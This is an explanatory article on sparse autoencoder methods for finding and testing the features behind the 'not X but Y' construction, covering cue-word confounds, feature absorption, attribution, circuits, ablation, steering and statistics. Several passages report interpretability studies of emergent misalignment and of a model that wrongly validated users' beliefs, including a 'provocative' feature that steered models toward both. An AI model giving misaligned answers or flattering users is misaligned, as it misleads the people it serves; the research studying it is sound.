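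The result closest to "not X but Y" concerns adversativity, the kind of contrast that "but" expresses. The chosen feature fired on 76 of 80 adversative sentences and on none of the 80 sentences in each of four control groups (sequence, cause, parallel and condition). But control sentences rarely need a "but", so the feature could be responding to the word itself rather than the contrast.

Jing and colleagues also used 50 English sentences to examine which linguistic phenomena are most prominent at each depth. Word forms and basic syntax were most prominent in layers 0 to 2, complex syntax in layers 3 to 8, discourse and pragmatics in layers 9 to 16, and deeper meaning and rhetoric in layers 17 to 31. The boundaries are loose, since metaphor appears in both the layer 3 to 8 group and the layer 17 to 31 group. A search for a rhetorical construction should therefore cover several depths.

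Finally, they changed some of the chosen features while the model wrote. Raising simile features to a strength of 10 made similes more prominent in 72 percent of comparisons judged by GPT-4o, against 52 percent for randomly chosen features. Setting them to zero reduced similes in 48 percent of comparisons, slightly fewer than the 52 percent for random features, so a high FRC did not guarantee that removing a feature would weaken the phenomenon. Politeness features had the intended effect more often than random ones, both when raised and when set to zero.

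### Features that respond to cue words

A feature may fire on a word that often accompanies a behaviour. Ma and colleagues tested this for the top 100 "reasoning" features in each of 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each feature, they found the words and short phrases that activated it most strongly in reasoning text. They then inserted two or three of these words or phrases into 64-token pieces of ordinary text and measured the feature's activation again.

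Inserting the words made 45 to 90 percent of the features significantly stronger, and the effect was large for 23 to 66 percent. Each feature was scored by its best result among several ways of inserting the words, which raises these figures. In two older Gemma 2 models, only 1 to 8 percent of features showed a large effect.

In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the inserted words raised the features' average strength from 417 to 550, close to the average of 558 on real reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. A few very strong features therefore probably explain most of the match in the averages, and the inserted words produced only part of a typical feature's response to reasoning text.

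Google's Gemini 3 Pro then examined 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted words. It proposed an explanation for what each one detected and wrote counterexamples, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine in the style of someone thinking aloud. It also reworded reasoning passages to stop the feature from firing. None of the 248 met the team's definition of a genuine reasoning feature. The definition is strict, and Gemini also judged whether each feature met it, so the result rules out less than it may seem to. For example, reasoning could still involve many features that each respond partly to style.

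Ma and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of sparsity. In this model, an activation contains a fixed cue of size 1 and a varied component, also of total size 1, spread randomly over 100 directions, so the component's typical size along each direction is 0.1. A penalty on the sum of the strengths shrinks every strength by a fixed amount and sets anything smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.2, the cue's strength falls to 0.8, so it keeps 64 percent of its squared size, while the varied component keeps about 1 percent. The model assumes a ready-made set of perpendicular directions, so it shows only why an SAE might favour cues.

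For "not X but Y", the obvious cue words are "not" and "but". Scattering them through unrelated text would be the closest copy of the experiment, but grammatical sentences make a better test:

| Sentence | Contains "not" and "but" | Makes a correction |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel was not cheap but expensive. | Yes | Yes |
| The hotel was not cheap but excellent. | Yes | No |
| The hotel was expensive rather than cheap. | No | Yes |
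| The hotel was expensive and excellent. | No | No |

A feature for the cue words "not" and "but" also fires on sentences that use them without correcting anything, and a feature for correction in general also fires on corrections that don't use those words. If a feature fires only on corrections that use the cue words, it may represent this particular form of the construction. The test needs many sentences of each type, along with versions that contain only "not" or only "but". If a feature fails, the label "corrective construction" is wrong, but the feature may still be useful. Since "not" is part of the construction, a feature that promotes it could affect how often the model begins one.

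### Split and absorbed features

An SAE may use several features for correction even if the model represents it as a single property. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied the first letter of a word, a property that is easy to check. In one Gemma Scope SAE, they found separate features for words beginning with a capital "L" and a small "l". This is called feature splitting, and it does little harm once a researcher notices it.

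A less obvious problem is feature absorption. Another Gemma Scope SAE had a feature that seemed to fire on words beginning with "s", but it did not fire on "short". A separate feature for that word fired instead. The "short" feature's decoder direction overlapped only about a fifth as much with the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's did, but the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component of the "short" feature's direction, the feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling.

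The training objective rewards this arrangement because it needs fewer active features. Every "short" begins with "s", so representing both the word and its first letter would normally take two features. If the "short" feature includes the direction for "s", that feature alone gives an equally good reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy SAE with four properties. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one property occurred only with another. They also found absorption in every one of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested.

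A general correction feature could have the same kind of gap. If "not just X but Y" has its own feature, the general one may be zero on those sentences. Its discovery score would fall, and a researcher might discard it or wrongly conclude that the model treats the two forms differently.

To detect splitting, Chanin and colleagues train a probe on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. A clear jump in accuracy means that the added feature covers cases the others miss. For absorption, it also helps to rank the features again using only the corrections on which the leading candidate is zero. In the first-letter test, SAEs with few active features per token tended to learn precise features that missed many cases, while SAEs with many active features tended to learn features that caught more cases but were less precise.

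### Constructions longer than a token

An ordinary SAE reconstructs each token's activation separately, and its training doesn't reward features for staying active across tokens. Activations carry context from earlier positions, so a feature can fire on the comma in "not a luxury, it's a necessity" because of the "not" before it. But the SAE may represent the construction with one feature at "not", another at the comma and a third at "necessity", so that each looks like a feature for a word or a punctuation mark.

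Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective to favour longer-lasting features. They reserve 20 percent of the features for "high-level" properties and train these to reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone. The other 80 percent fill in what is missing. An additional term rewards high-level strengths that resemble those on the previous token of the same text more than those on tokens from other texts:

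loss = −log [exp(similarity to own previous token) ÷ sum of exp(similarity to the previous token in each text of the batch)]

The comparison with other texts prevents an easy solution in which the high-level features never change at all.

The team trained these SAEs on Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, the SAEs explained 75 percent of the variance in the activations, the same as a Matryoshka SAE, which has a similar two-part division but no such term. The high-level features scored 0.10 on a measure of how sharply feature strengths change between neighbouring tokens, compared with 0.15 for the corresponding part of the Matryoshka SAE. Probes on the new features identified a text's topic and a token's source passage more accurately, and parts of speech about as well. Steering with the high-level features produced more coherent text for a given degree of success.

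The gains depend on how far apart the compared tokens are. In Pythia, Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random one from up to about 25 tokens earlier, instead of with the previous token. This raised accuracy at identifying the passage by 11 percentage points but lowered accuracy on parts of speech by 10.

The corrective construction lies between these extremes, since it is longer than a word but much shorter than a topic. Bhalla and colleagues did not test any construction of this kind. A high-level feature for persuasive prose might stay active across a whole speech, including before each "not". It would then be a good candidate for explaining why some texts contain so many corrections, but we could not use its steady activation to predict where the next one begins.

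## How is each feature's contribution estimated?

To measure a feature's contribution to a completion directly, one can remove the feature, rerun the model on the same text and see how much less probable the completion becomes. Each removal needs its own run, called a forward pass, so testing 262,000 features on 50 pairs of completions would take 26.2 million forward passes for a single layer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing, of OpenAI, typically use an SAE with 2 million features. They estimate the effect of every removal at once, with a calculation called attribution.

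Attribution uses backpropagation, which model training uses to find how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. It can also find how a small change in each entry of an activation would affect the probability of a completion. One backward pass gives these effects for every token position, and one matrix multiplication then converts them into a value for every feature. For 50 pairs, the calculation takes 100 forward and 100 backward passes.

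### The attribution formula

The loss L is the negative log-probability of the completion, so a lower loss means a more probable completion. The activation at one token of the prompt is h, the average activation over a large set of other prompts is h̄, and a feature's decoder direction, which has length 1, is d. The dot product h·d, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, is the activation's projection onto d. It measures how far the activation extends along d.

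Dupre la Tour and Mossing define removal as replacing this projection with its average value, h̄·d, and leaving the rest of the activation alone:

h′ = h − ((h − h̄)·d) d

The gradient g lists the slope of L with respect to each entry of h. A first-order Taylor expansion treats L as a straight line with that slope:

L(h′) ≈ L(h) + g·(h′ − h)

Substituting the first line into the second gives the attribution:

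attribution = −(g·d) × ((h − h̄)·d) ≈ L(h′) − L(h)

The first factor, g·d, is the slope of the loss along the feature's direction. The second is how far the feature is above its baseline. The minus sign is needed because removing a feature that is above its baseline moves the activation backwards along d. A positive attribution means removing the feature would raise the loss, so the feature made the completion more probable.

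| Slope of the loss (g·d) | Feature's level | Attribution | Effect on the completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Above baseline | Positive | Its high level made it more probable |
| Positive | Above baseline | Negative | Its high level made it less probable |
| Negative | Below baseline | Negative | Its low level made it less probable |
| Positive | Below baseline | Positive | Its low level made it more probable |

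The last two rows depend on using the average as the baseline. A feature's strength can't fall below zero, so with a baseline of zero an inactive feature would always have an attribution of zero, even though a low level can matter. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined features that had weakened after a model was trained on bad advice. Restoring the one that had weakened most, which was associated with clear explanatory prose, brought the share of misaligned answers below 1 percent. A feature that makes the corrective construction less likely and is weaker than usual in persuasive answers would belong in the last row.

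The formula uses the projection of the whole activation, which can differ from the feature's strength. In the four-feature toy SAE, feature 3 has a strength of zero, but its projection h·d is −3.0. A researcher can estimate the effect of ablating the feature itself by replacing the second factor with z − z̄, the feature's strength minus its average strength.

### The attribution difference

Many features make any sensible completion more probable, for instance by representing the topic or the language. To cancel their effect, Dupre la Tour and Mossing take two completions of the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without it, and subtract the second attribution from the first. The two completions share the prompt's activations, so only the gradients differ. With g₁ for the completion that has the construction and g₂ for the other,

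attribution difference = −((g₁ − g₂)·d) × ((h − h̄)·d)

This estimates how far removing the feature would lower the log-probability of the first completion relative to the second. Here is an illustration with invented numbers, in which both features stand 3.0 above their baselines:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the loss, with the construction | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Slope of the loss, without it | −0.25 | +0.10 |
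| Attribution, with the construction | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Attribution, without it | 0.75 | −0.30 |
| Attribution difference | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Feature A has the larger attribution for the completion with the construction, but it supports the plain completion almost as much. Feature B is the better candidate because it makes the construction more probable and the plain completion less probable. Removing B would multiply the odds of the construction over the plain completion by about e^−0.60 = 0.55, while removing A would multiply them by only 0.86.

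Ranking features by slope alone would give a different order. Suppose a feature C has slopes of −0.50 and +0.50 but is only 0.1 above its baseline. The gap between its slopes is five times B's, yet its attribution difference is 0.10, the smallest of the three. Raising C could push the model towards the construction, but C contributed little to this completion. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore recommend the gradient alone for finding features to steer with, and attribution for finding the features that caused a completion.

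For the same reason, they think the completions should be sampled from the model itself. A feature can't have caused the model to write a sentence that came from another model or a person. Such a sentence may also contain words the model would almost never choose, and the features with the largest attributions may then relate more to those words than to the construction.

Each feature's attribution is averaged over the tokens of the prompt, not the completion. Including completion tokens would distort a search for the cause of "not X but Y". A feature that fires on "not" might help the model predict "but" and so rank highest, even though it became active only after the model had produced "not".

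Averaging a feature's estimated contribution over many tokens and prompts also reduces noise. This is possible because a feature has the same direction wherever it appears. Attributions to individual input words could not be averaged across prompts that contain different words.

### Two OpenAI case studies

Dupre la Tour and Mossing first tried the method on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Their model had learned to give inaccurate health information. They sampled 35 pairs of answers from prompts that only sometimes led to misaligned answers, and selected the 100 features with the largest attribution differences. Many of these features promoted words obviously connected to misbehaviour. The top token was "outrage" for the first feature, "murdering" for the second and "fraudulent" for the fourth.

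For comparison, the researchers selected another 100 features by activation difference, meaning how much more strongly a feature fired in the misaligned model than in a separate aligned one. They steered with each feature on both lists, and GPT-5 graded the answers. The features chosen by attribution had a larger average effect, and more of them could reduce misalignment in the misaligned model or induce it in the aligned one.

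The second study examined a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. It used 148 pairs, and the attribution list again did better in both respects.

The same feature had the largest attribution difference in both studies. It also steered the aligned model towards each behaviour more strongly than any other feature on either list, with reported increases of 53 percent in misalignment and 40 percent in undesirable validation. Its top tokens include "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "utterly", and it fires most strongly on emotionally charged political argument. The researchers named it the "provocative" feature because the model wrote aggressive and inflammatory text when they steered with it.

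These results support using attribution to choose candidates, but the two lists differed in their data as well as their scoring method. The activation list came from comparing two models, while the attribution list came from comparing two kinds of answer by one model, so some of attribution's advantage could come from the paired answers. A more informative comparison would rank features by both scores on the same pairs, with the activation score taken over the answers.

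The provocative feature represents a tone that contributed to two behaviours that seem to have little in common. The leading candidate feature for "not X but Y" could likewise represent persuasive or dramatic writing in general. If so, removing it would change much more than the construction.

### A construction in the middle of an answer

Misaligned answers can differ from their first word, but a corrective construction usually appears partway through an answer. The method still works if everything before the onset token counts as the prompt, including the part of the answer already written:

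1. Cut the answer just before the onset token, for example after "For this town, the library is", and sample a pair of continuations ("not a luxury, it's a necessity" and "a necessity").
2. Run the model on each, compute the loss on the continuation only, and backpropagate to the SAE's layer.
3. Compute every feature's attribution at each token before the cut, and subtract the second continuation's attribution from the first's.
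4. Add up the differences over the tokens, and average the totals over many pairs.

Step 4 adds a feature's contributions over token positions, whereas Dupre la Tour and Mossing average them. This choice doesn't change the ranking within one pair, but here the text before the cut might be 20 tokens long in one pair and 400 in another. If a feature acts only at the last token, averaging would give it a twentieth as much weight in the longer text as in the shorter one. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) also adds over positions when its texts don't follow a fixed template.

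The log-probability of a continuation is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a feature's attribution is also a sum over tokens. In "not a luxury, it's a necessity", the part for "not" reflects the choice to negate. The part for "a luxury" depends mostly on the topic, and the part for "it's a necessity" reflects both the choice to add a replacement and the choice of words. Computing the loss only on the onset token, "not", removes these other two parts, which might otherwise dominate the total.

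However, a feature that promotes every kind of negation would score well on the onset token. A researcher can look for features that specifically promote the replacement by moving the cut to just after "not a luxury" and comparing ", it's a necessity" with " the council can cut". A feature that scores well on both tests is a better candidate for the construction than one that passes only the first. But the model has already written the negation by the second cut, so some high-scoring features will be responding to "not".

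### Where the estimate fails

The formula assumes that the slope of the loss stays roughly constant between the feature's actual level and its baseline. Suppose that only two next tokens are possible, "not" and "a", and that the logit of "not" is higher by 4, which gives it a probability of 0.98. If removing a feature lowers this difference by 6, to −2, the probability falls to 0.12 and the loss on "not" rises by 2.11. But because the initial probability is close to 1, the slope there is only −0.018 per unit, and the estimated rise is 0.018 × 6 = 0.11, about a twentieth of the true value.

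The attribution difference avoids this error. For the completion that begins with "a", the slope is +0.982, so the attribution is −5.89. The difference is 0.11 + 5.89 = 6.00, which equals the change in the logit lead even though both attributions are wrong on their own. This works because the step that turns logits into probabilities cancels in the difference, but only at the first token where the completions differ, which is another reason to compute the loss there.

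Integrated gradients is a more general remedy. It averages the slope at several points between the actual level and the baseline:

attribution ≈ −(average of g·d along the path) × ((h − h̄)·d)

Marks and colleagues use ten equally spaced points. In the example above, ten points starting from the baseline give an estimate of 2.37 for the loss on "not", much closer to 2.11. Features in the same layer don't depend on each other, so the same ten passes work for all of them. The method takes a lot of compute when each component needs its own path. Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that treating every attention head separately in a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 25 GPU-days per task.

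Other errors arise between the SAE's layer and the output. In each layer, the model rescales its activations to a standard size (normalisation) and decides which earlier tokens to attend to, and both steps respond to an edit in a curved way. Zhang and Wang show that the leading error is

½ δᵀHδ

where δ is the edit and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score. It therefore grows with the square of the edit, so doubling an edit doubles the estimate but roughly quadruples the error. They also found that the curvature of the edited component itself says almost nothing about the size of the error, because most of the error comes from the rest of the network. As a warning sign, they divide this term by the size of the first-order estimate. A ratio near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate.

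The accuracy of first-order estimates depends on what the researcher edits. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replaced the entire output of an MLP block in GPT-2 Large with its output on a different prompt. The first-order estimates were almost uncorrelated with the measured effects (0.006). Their method still uses a single backward pass but treats some quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the normalisation scale, which raised the correlation to 0.956.

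Changing one SAE feature is a much smaller edit. Zhang and Wang checked about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2 Small and found a correlation above 0.999 between estimated and measured effects. Guo and colleagues compared gradient estimates with real ablations in four models and found that the estimates usually had the right sign. Marks and colleagues found that plain attribution was accurate for most features but too low in the earliest layers, where an edit has the most layers left to pass through. Plain attribution is therefore a reasonable first filter for features in the middle and late layers.

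A few real ablations can also improve the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the error in a component's estimated effect tends to recur from prompt to prompt. They measured the errors on some prompts and used them to correct average effects on others, which reduced the error of those averages by 75 to 79 percent on a factual recall task. The components were attention heads, so the gain for SAE features could differ.

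### Circuits of features

Attribution at one layer gives a list of features but doesn't show how they work together. Marks and colleagues extended it to many layers by treating every feature at every token position as a node in a graph. They also gave each SAE's reconstruction error a node, so that the graph still represents everything the model computes. To get a sparse feature circuit from this graph, they estimated each node's effect on the output with integrated gradients, kept the nodes above a threshold, and estimated the connections between them in a similar way.

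Marks and colleagues mainly tested agreement between subject and verb. Given "The girl that the teacher sees", a model should continue with "has", while "The girls that the teacher sees" needs "have". They measured a circuit's faithfulness by setting every node outside it to that node's average value. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every node averaged.

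Feature circuits with about 100 nodes explained most of the performance of Pythia-70M, and circuits with about 500 did so for Gemma 2 2B. Circuits of individual neurons needed about 1,500 and 50,000 units, respectively, to explain half. This comparison favors the feature circuits because they include error nodes, which can each hold far more information than a neuron. The feature circuits performed much worse without the residual stream's error nodes, so the named features did not capture the whole mechanism.

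The circuits are easy to follow. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and others promote the matching verb form. Gemma also has features that stay active throughout a noun phrase and track its grammatical number. "Not X but Y" poses a similar problem, since the model has to continue appropriately after an X of any length. The model might have a feature that stays active from "not" until Y begins, and a circuit could show whether such a feature affects the choice of "but" or "it's".

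A single construction can also have more than one cause. Marks and colleagues collected texts in which Pythia-70M correctly predicted "to" before a verb, and found two mechanisms. One responds to words that "to" can follow directly, as in "asked to", and the other to objects that come between such a word and "to", as in "direct the user to". "It's not X, it's Y" and "not only X but Y" may also depend on different features, so averaging attribution over all forms could hide a feature that matters for only one of them.

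Marks and colleagues also used circuits to change a model's behaviour. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it mostly learned to detect gender. Its circuit in Pythia-70M contained 67 features, and a person judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession. Setting those 55 to zero raised accuracy on a balanced set from 61.9 to 88.5 percent, while setting the same number of random features to zero did not change it.

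### How stable the results are

Connections between features are harder to estimate than a feature's effect on the output, because the SAE at the next layer selects which features are active. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examines this problem for TopK SAEs, which keep only the K highest-scoring features. An attribution graph predicts how a change to one feature affects features in the next layer, but it assumes that the same features stay active.

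For example, suppose K is 2 and the three highest scores are 5.0, 2.0 and 1.9. If removing an earlier feature lowers the second score to 1.8, the third feature takes the second's place. The second feature's strength drops from 2.0 to zero and the third's rises from zero to 1.9, although no score moved by more than 0.2. The graph would predict a drop of 0.2 in the second feature and no change in the third.

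In five public pairs of TopK SAEs, removing a single feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. Li measured the graph's error relative to the true change in strengths, so 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is as bad as predicting no change. In one pair from Pythia-70M, the median error was 0.739. It fell to 0.121 when Li added the predicted changes to all the scores and then selected the top K again. For a pair of ReLU SAEs, which don't limit how many features can be active, the graph's error was 0.075 without this extra step.

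The corrected graph predicted feature strengths better than the ordinary graph, but it predicted their effect on the model's output worse. Li put both sets of predicted strengths back into the model and compared the resulting change in its preference between two verb forms with the actual change. The average error was 0.285 with the corrected graph, 0.146 with the ordinary graph and 0.237 for a prediction of no change. When features switch on and off, the reconstruction changes more than the activation. In the real model, a change in the reconstruction error makes up for this difference, but the test left that change out.

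This fragility affects circuits that link SAEs in different layers. It does not affect the attribution formula for a single layer, because the path from that layer to the output runs through the model's own computations and no second SAE. When searching for the source of "not X but Y", it is therefore safer to start by ranking features separately in several layers, and to treat any connections between features in different layers as provisional. This applies especially to Qwen-Scope, whose SAEs use TopK.

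Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, which involve no SAEs, can also be unstable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) kept the highest-scoring 5 percent of connections in each test. Circuits found with integrated gradients recovered the model's behaviour in all 69 cases, but those found with plain attribution fell short in 17 of 59. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that when the replacement value and the way of averaging over examples were changed, the resulting circuit and the typical one shared only 8.6 percent of the connections that appeared in either.

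The estimates also depend on the choice of examples. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that circuits found with integrated gradients change when researchers draw a new sample of prompts from the same source, and that different sentence templates activate different circuits. A simple precaution for "not X but Y" is to split the pairs in half at random, rank the features on each half and keep those near the top of both lists. Doing this separately for each form of the construction would also prevent one common form from determining the whole ranking.

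## How do ablation and steering test whether a feature causes the construction?

Attribution estimates how much a change to a feature would affect the model's output. To test whether the feature helps cause the corrective construction, researchers change it while the model generates text and count how often "not X but Y" appears. They test only the top candidates because each feature requires hundreds of responses.

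### Four ways to edit a feature

Write h for the activation at one token, z for the feature's strength there, z̄ for its average strength and d for its decoder direction. The edited activation h′ is

zero ablation: h′ = h − z d

mean ablation: h′ = h − (z − z̄) d

clamping to a value c: h′ = h + (c − z) d

additive steering: h′ = h + α d

Both kinds of ablation and clamping replace the strength with a chosen value. Additive steering shifts it by the same amount everywhere, whether or not the feature was active. For a feature with an average strength of 0.5, the edits change the amount of d in the activation as follows:

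| Edit | Token with strength 3 | Token with strength 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | −3 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| Clamping to 10 | +7 | +10 |
| Steering, α = 4 | +4 | +4 |
| Steering, α = −4 | −4 | −4 |

The last edit implies strengths of −1 and −4, which the SAE can never produce. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) avoids negative strengths by applying ReLU to the edited values, which would turn the last row into a zero ablation. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) prefers ablation to steering because ablation has no strength to tune. With steering, a researcher can keep raising α until an effect appears.

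All four formulas start from h, so they preserve the SAE's reconstruction error. The result therefore doesn't include the effect of removing that error. But if part of the cause is in the error, no ablation removes that part.

Subtracting a feature's contribution doesn't always bring its measured strength to zero. In the four-feature toy SAE, zero ablation of feature 1 leaves the activation (1.1, −1.0, −1.1), from which the encoder still computes a strength of 0.50 for feature 1. The gap can be larger in practice. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined a feature in Gemma 2 2B whose encoder score rose by only 0.28 for each unit of decoder direction they added, so they reran the encoder after each edit to check the strength they had reached.

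### Why zero and mean ablation can disagree

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, compare a component's value a in one context with its value a′ in a matched context where the model behaves differently. With m for the midpoint of the two values and Δ = a′ − a, setting the component to v amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) ÷ Δ

A dose of 1 changes nothing, 0 puts the component at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the value from the other context. Doses below −1 go further than the natural difference between the contexts. Here are two invented features:

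| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Strength where the model tends to write "not X but Y" | 6 | 2 |
| Strength in a matched context where it doesn't | 4 | 0 |
| Average strength | 3 | 0.2 |
| Dose from zero ablation | −5 | −1 |
| Dose from mean ablation | −2 | −0.8 |

For feature B, both ablations come close to replacing its activation in one context with its activation in the other. Feature A is active in both contexts, so zero ablation removes much more than the difference between its two activations and could disrupt the writing in general. Ahmad and colleagues tested neurons and similar components on true-or-false questions, but the calculation applies to any feature.

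Most SAE features are inactive on most tokens, so zero is a natural replacement value when ablating them. Mean ablation would add a little of the feature at all those tokens. For a feature that is active almost everywhere, the mean is safer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a third option, resample ablation, which replaces the feature's activation with random draws from its distribution. If a drop in "not X but Y" appears with one kind of ablation but not another, the replacement value may have caused it.

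### How strong is a steering coefficient?

The same coefficient α can have a small effect in one model and an overwhelming effect in another. One reason is that decoder directions differ in length, so researchers often divide each direction by its length before steering. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) did this but still needed coefficients of 8 to 14 in Llama and 200 to 1,200 in Gemma. The paper attributes the gap mainly to decoder length, but the division should already have removed that difference. Activation size is a more likely explanation. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) measured average activation lengths of about 35 in a Llama model, 772 in a Gemma model and 1,577 in a Qwen model.

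A coefficient that accounts for both lengths is

α = k × (typical length of h) ÷ (length of d)

In its study of helpful-assistant features, OpenAI set k to 0.4 and scaled by the median activation length. Without such scaling, comparisons between models can be misleading. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), the same raw coefficient moved the activation by 12 to 27 percent of its length, depending on the size of the Qwen3 model.

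When researchers clamp a feature, they usually express the target as a multiple of the feature's maximum strength. This multiple doesn't depend on decoder length. Templeton and colleagues typically used multiples between −10 and 10, and found that interesting effects usually required values outside the observed range. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically wrote nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

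Even edits of equal length can have effects of different sizes. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that a feature whose decoder direction has many close neighbours can change a model's refusals at a much lower coefficient than an isolated feature. A fair comparison therefore requires testing each feature at several strengths. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) choose the strength with the largest effect among those that leave at most 10 percent of responses incoherent. They take this rule from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025).

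If several features together represent the construction, a researcher can add their directions. The sum is longer than each direction alone, so the researcher has to lower the coefficient to keep the edit the same size. For example, three perpendicular directions of length 1 add up to a vector of length √3, or about 1.73.

### Letting the model write

A full test of a candidate feature has five steps:

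1. Choose the feature, the layer, the tokens to edit, the strength and the detector using one set of prompts.
2. Take new prompts on other topics, in genres where the model often uses the construction.
3. Have the model answer each prompt with and without the edit, using the same sampling settings.
4. Count the construction in both sets of answers, without knowing which set an answer came from.
5. Repeat with control features.

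Separate prompts matter because a feature can rank highly through some accident of the prompts used to rank it. It also matters to test free writing, since a lower probability of "not" at one marked position doesn't guarantee fewer corrections overall. The model may start a correction a sentence later, or switch to "Y, not X".

The edit can also change how often the detector is wrong. Che and Li steered a model towards saying that it didn't know an answer. Before steering, a search for set phrases found 130 such responses out of 400, and a language model acting as judge found 132. After steering, the phrase search found 369 and the judge found 316. The phrase search, which had performed well on ordinary text, therefore overstated the increase from steering by about 14 percentage points (60 instead of 46). For "not X but Y", a person should check flagged and unflagged passages from text generated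 both with and without the edit.

### Controls

Almost any edit changes a model's text somewhat. When Jing and colleagues set randomly chosen features to zero, similes became weaker in about half of the comparisons. A candidate feature therefore has to have a larger effect than random features edited in the same way.

These random features should be about as active as the candidate. Ablating a feature that never fires on the test prompts changes nothing, so any candidate would look good by comparison. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired each feature with a random one whose average strength when active was within a factor of two of its own. For sets of features, Che and Li matched the number of features and how often they fired.

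Vetter and colleagues applied a demanding version of this control to steering. They ranked features by how much their strengths changed when training made a model misaligned, then picked about 30 per model from the top 200 whose descriptions suggested bad behaviour. For comparison, they also steered with 50 random features from the same 200. At each feature's best strength, the chosen features produced coherent misaligned answers 2.2 to 4.6 percent of the time on average across three models, compared with 0.06 to 0.20 percent for the random ones. The equivalent test for "not X but Y" would compare the candidate feature with other features that also fire in persuasive prose.

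Researchers also need to measure what else changed in the text:

| What happens after ablation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only "not X but Y" falls | The feature contributes specifically to the construction |
| Plain negations such as "it is not open on Mondays" fall too | The feature promotes negation in general |
| Rhetorical questions, lists of three and metaphors fall too | The feature promotes a persuasive or dramatic style |
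| Answers get shorter and the rate per 1,000 words stays the same | The model writes less, so it has fewer chances to use the construction |
| Fluency falls | The edit damages the model's writing |
| Random features cause a similar fall | The effect is not specific to this feature |

The same measurements apply to steering, which risks increasing all of these at once. Length needs particular care because, in the Mandarin study, optional corrections tended to come late in an answer. An edit that removes closing paragraphs could therefore lower even the rate per 1,000 words.

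### Is a fall from 30 to 16 convincing?

Suppose that 30 of 200 responses contain the construction without the edit and 16 of 200 contain it with the edit. The share falls from 15 to 8 percent, a difference of 7 percentage points. Treating the responses as independent,

standard error = √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200 + 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 200) = 0.032

95% interval = 0.07 ± 1.96 × 0.032 ≈ 0.01 to 0.13

The true fall is plausibly between about 1 and 13 points, so the edit may have done almost nothing or removed most of the corrections. The p-value is about 0.028, which would count as significant if this were the only feature tested.

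A p-value of 0.028 is much weaker evidence if the feature is the best of 100 tested. If none of them had any effect, about five would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0005, far below 0.028. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which Cho, Wu and colleagues used for 208 tests, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results called significant, and compares the smallest p-value with 0.0005, the next with 0.001 and so on. A p-value of 0.028 would pass only if more than half of the 100 features had p-values at least that small.

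A researcher would need about 770 responses with the edit and 770 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true fall from 15 to 8 percent at the 0.0005 threshold. Screening all 100 features with 200 responses each and then retesting the best five on new prompts takes less computation. At the 0.01 threshold for five tests, the retest requires about 480 responses per condition. It will usually show a smaller effect, because the best five ranked highest partly by chance.

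If all 100 features share one set of unedited responses and that set contains unusually many corrections, editing any feature will seem to reduce them. Random features reveal this problem because editing them will show the same fall. The interval above is also probably too narrow if the 200 responses are ten answers to each of 20 prompts, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other. The usual remedy is to compute the interval by resampling whole prompts.

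Comparing the two answers to each prompt can make the test more sensitive. Suppose there are 200 prompts, and the construction disappears from 20 answers and appears in 6 others. The totals are still 30 and 16, but an exact test on those 26 changes gives a p-value of about 0.009. This is stronger evidence, but it is still not significant after correcting for 100 features.

### Steering shows what a feature can do

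If raising a feature makes the model write "not X but Y" much more often, and raising random features doesn't, the feature's direction can produce the construction, but the model may not rely on that feature when it writes normally. Che and Li separate these two claims using a published feature in Gemma 2 2B that fires on unfamiliar names. Steering with it at about twice the length of the activation raised the share of questions the model declined to answer for lack of knowledge from 33 to 79 percent.

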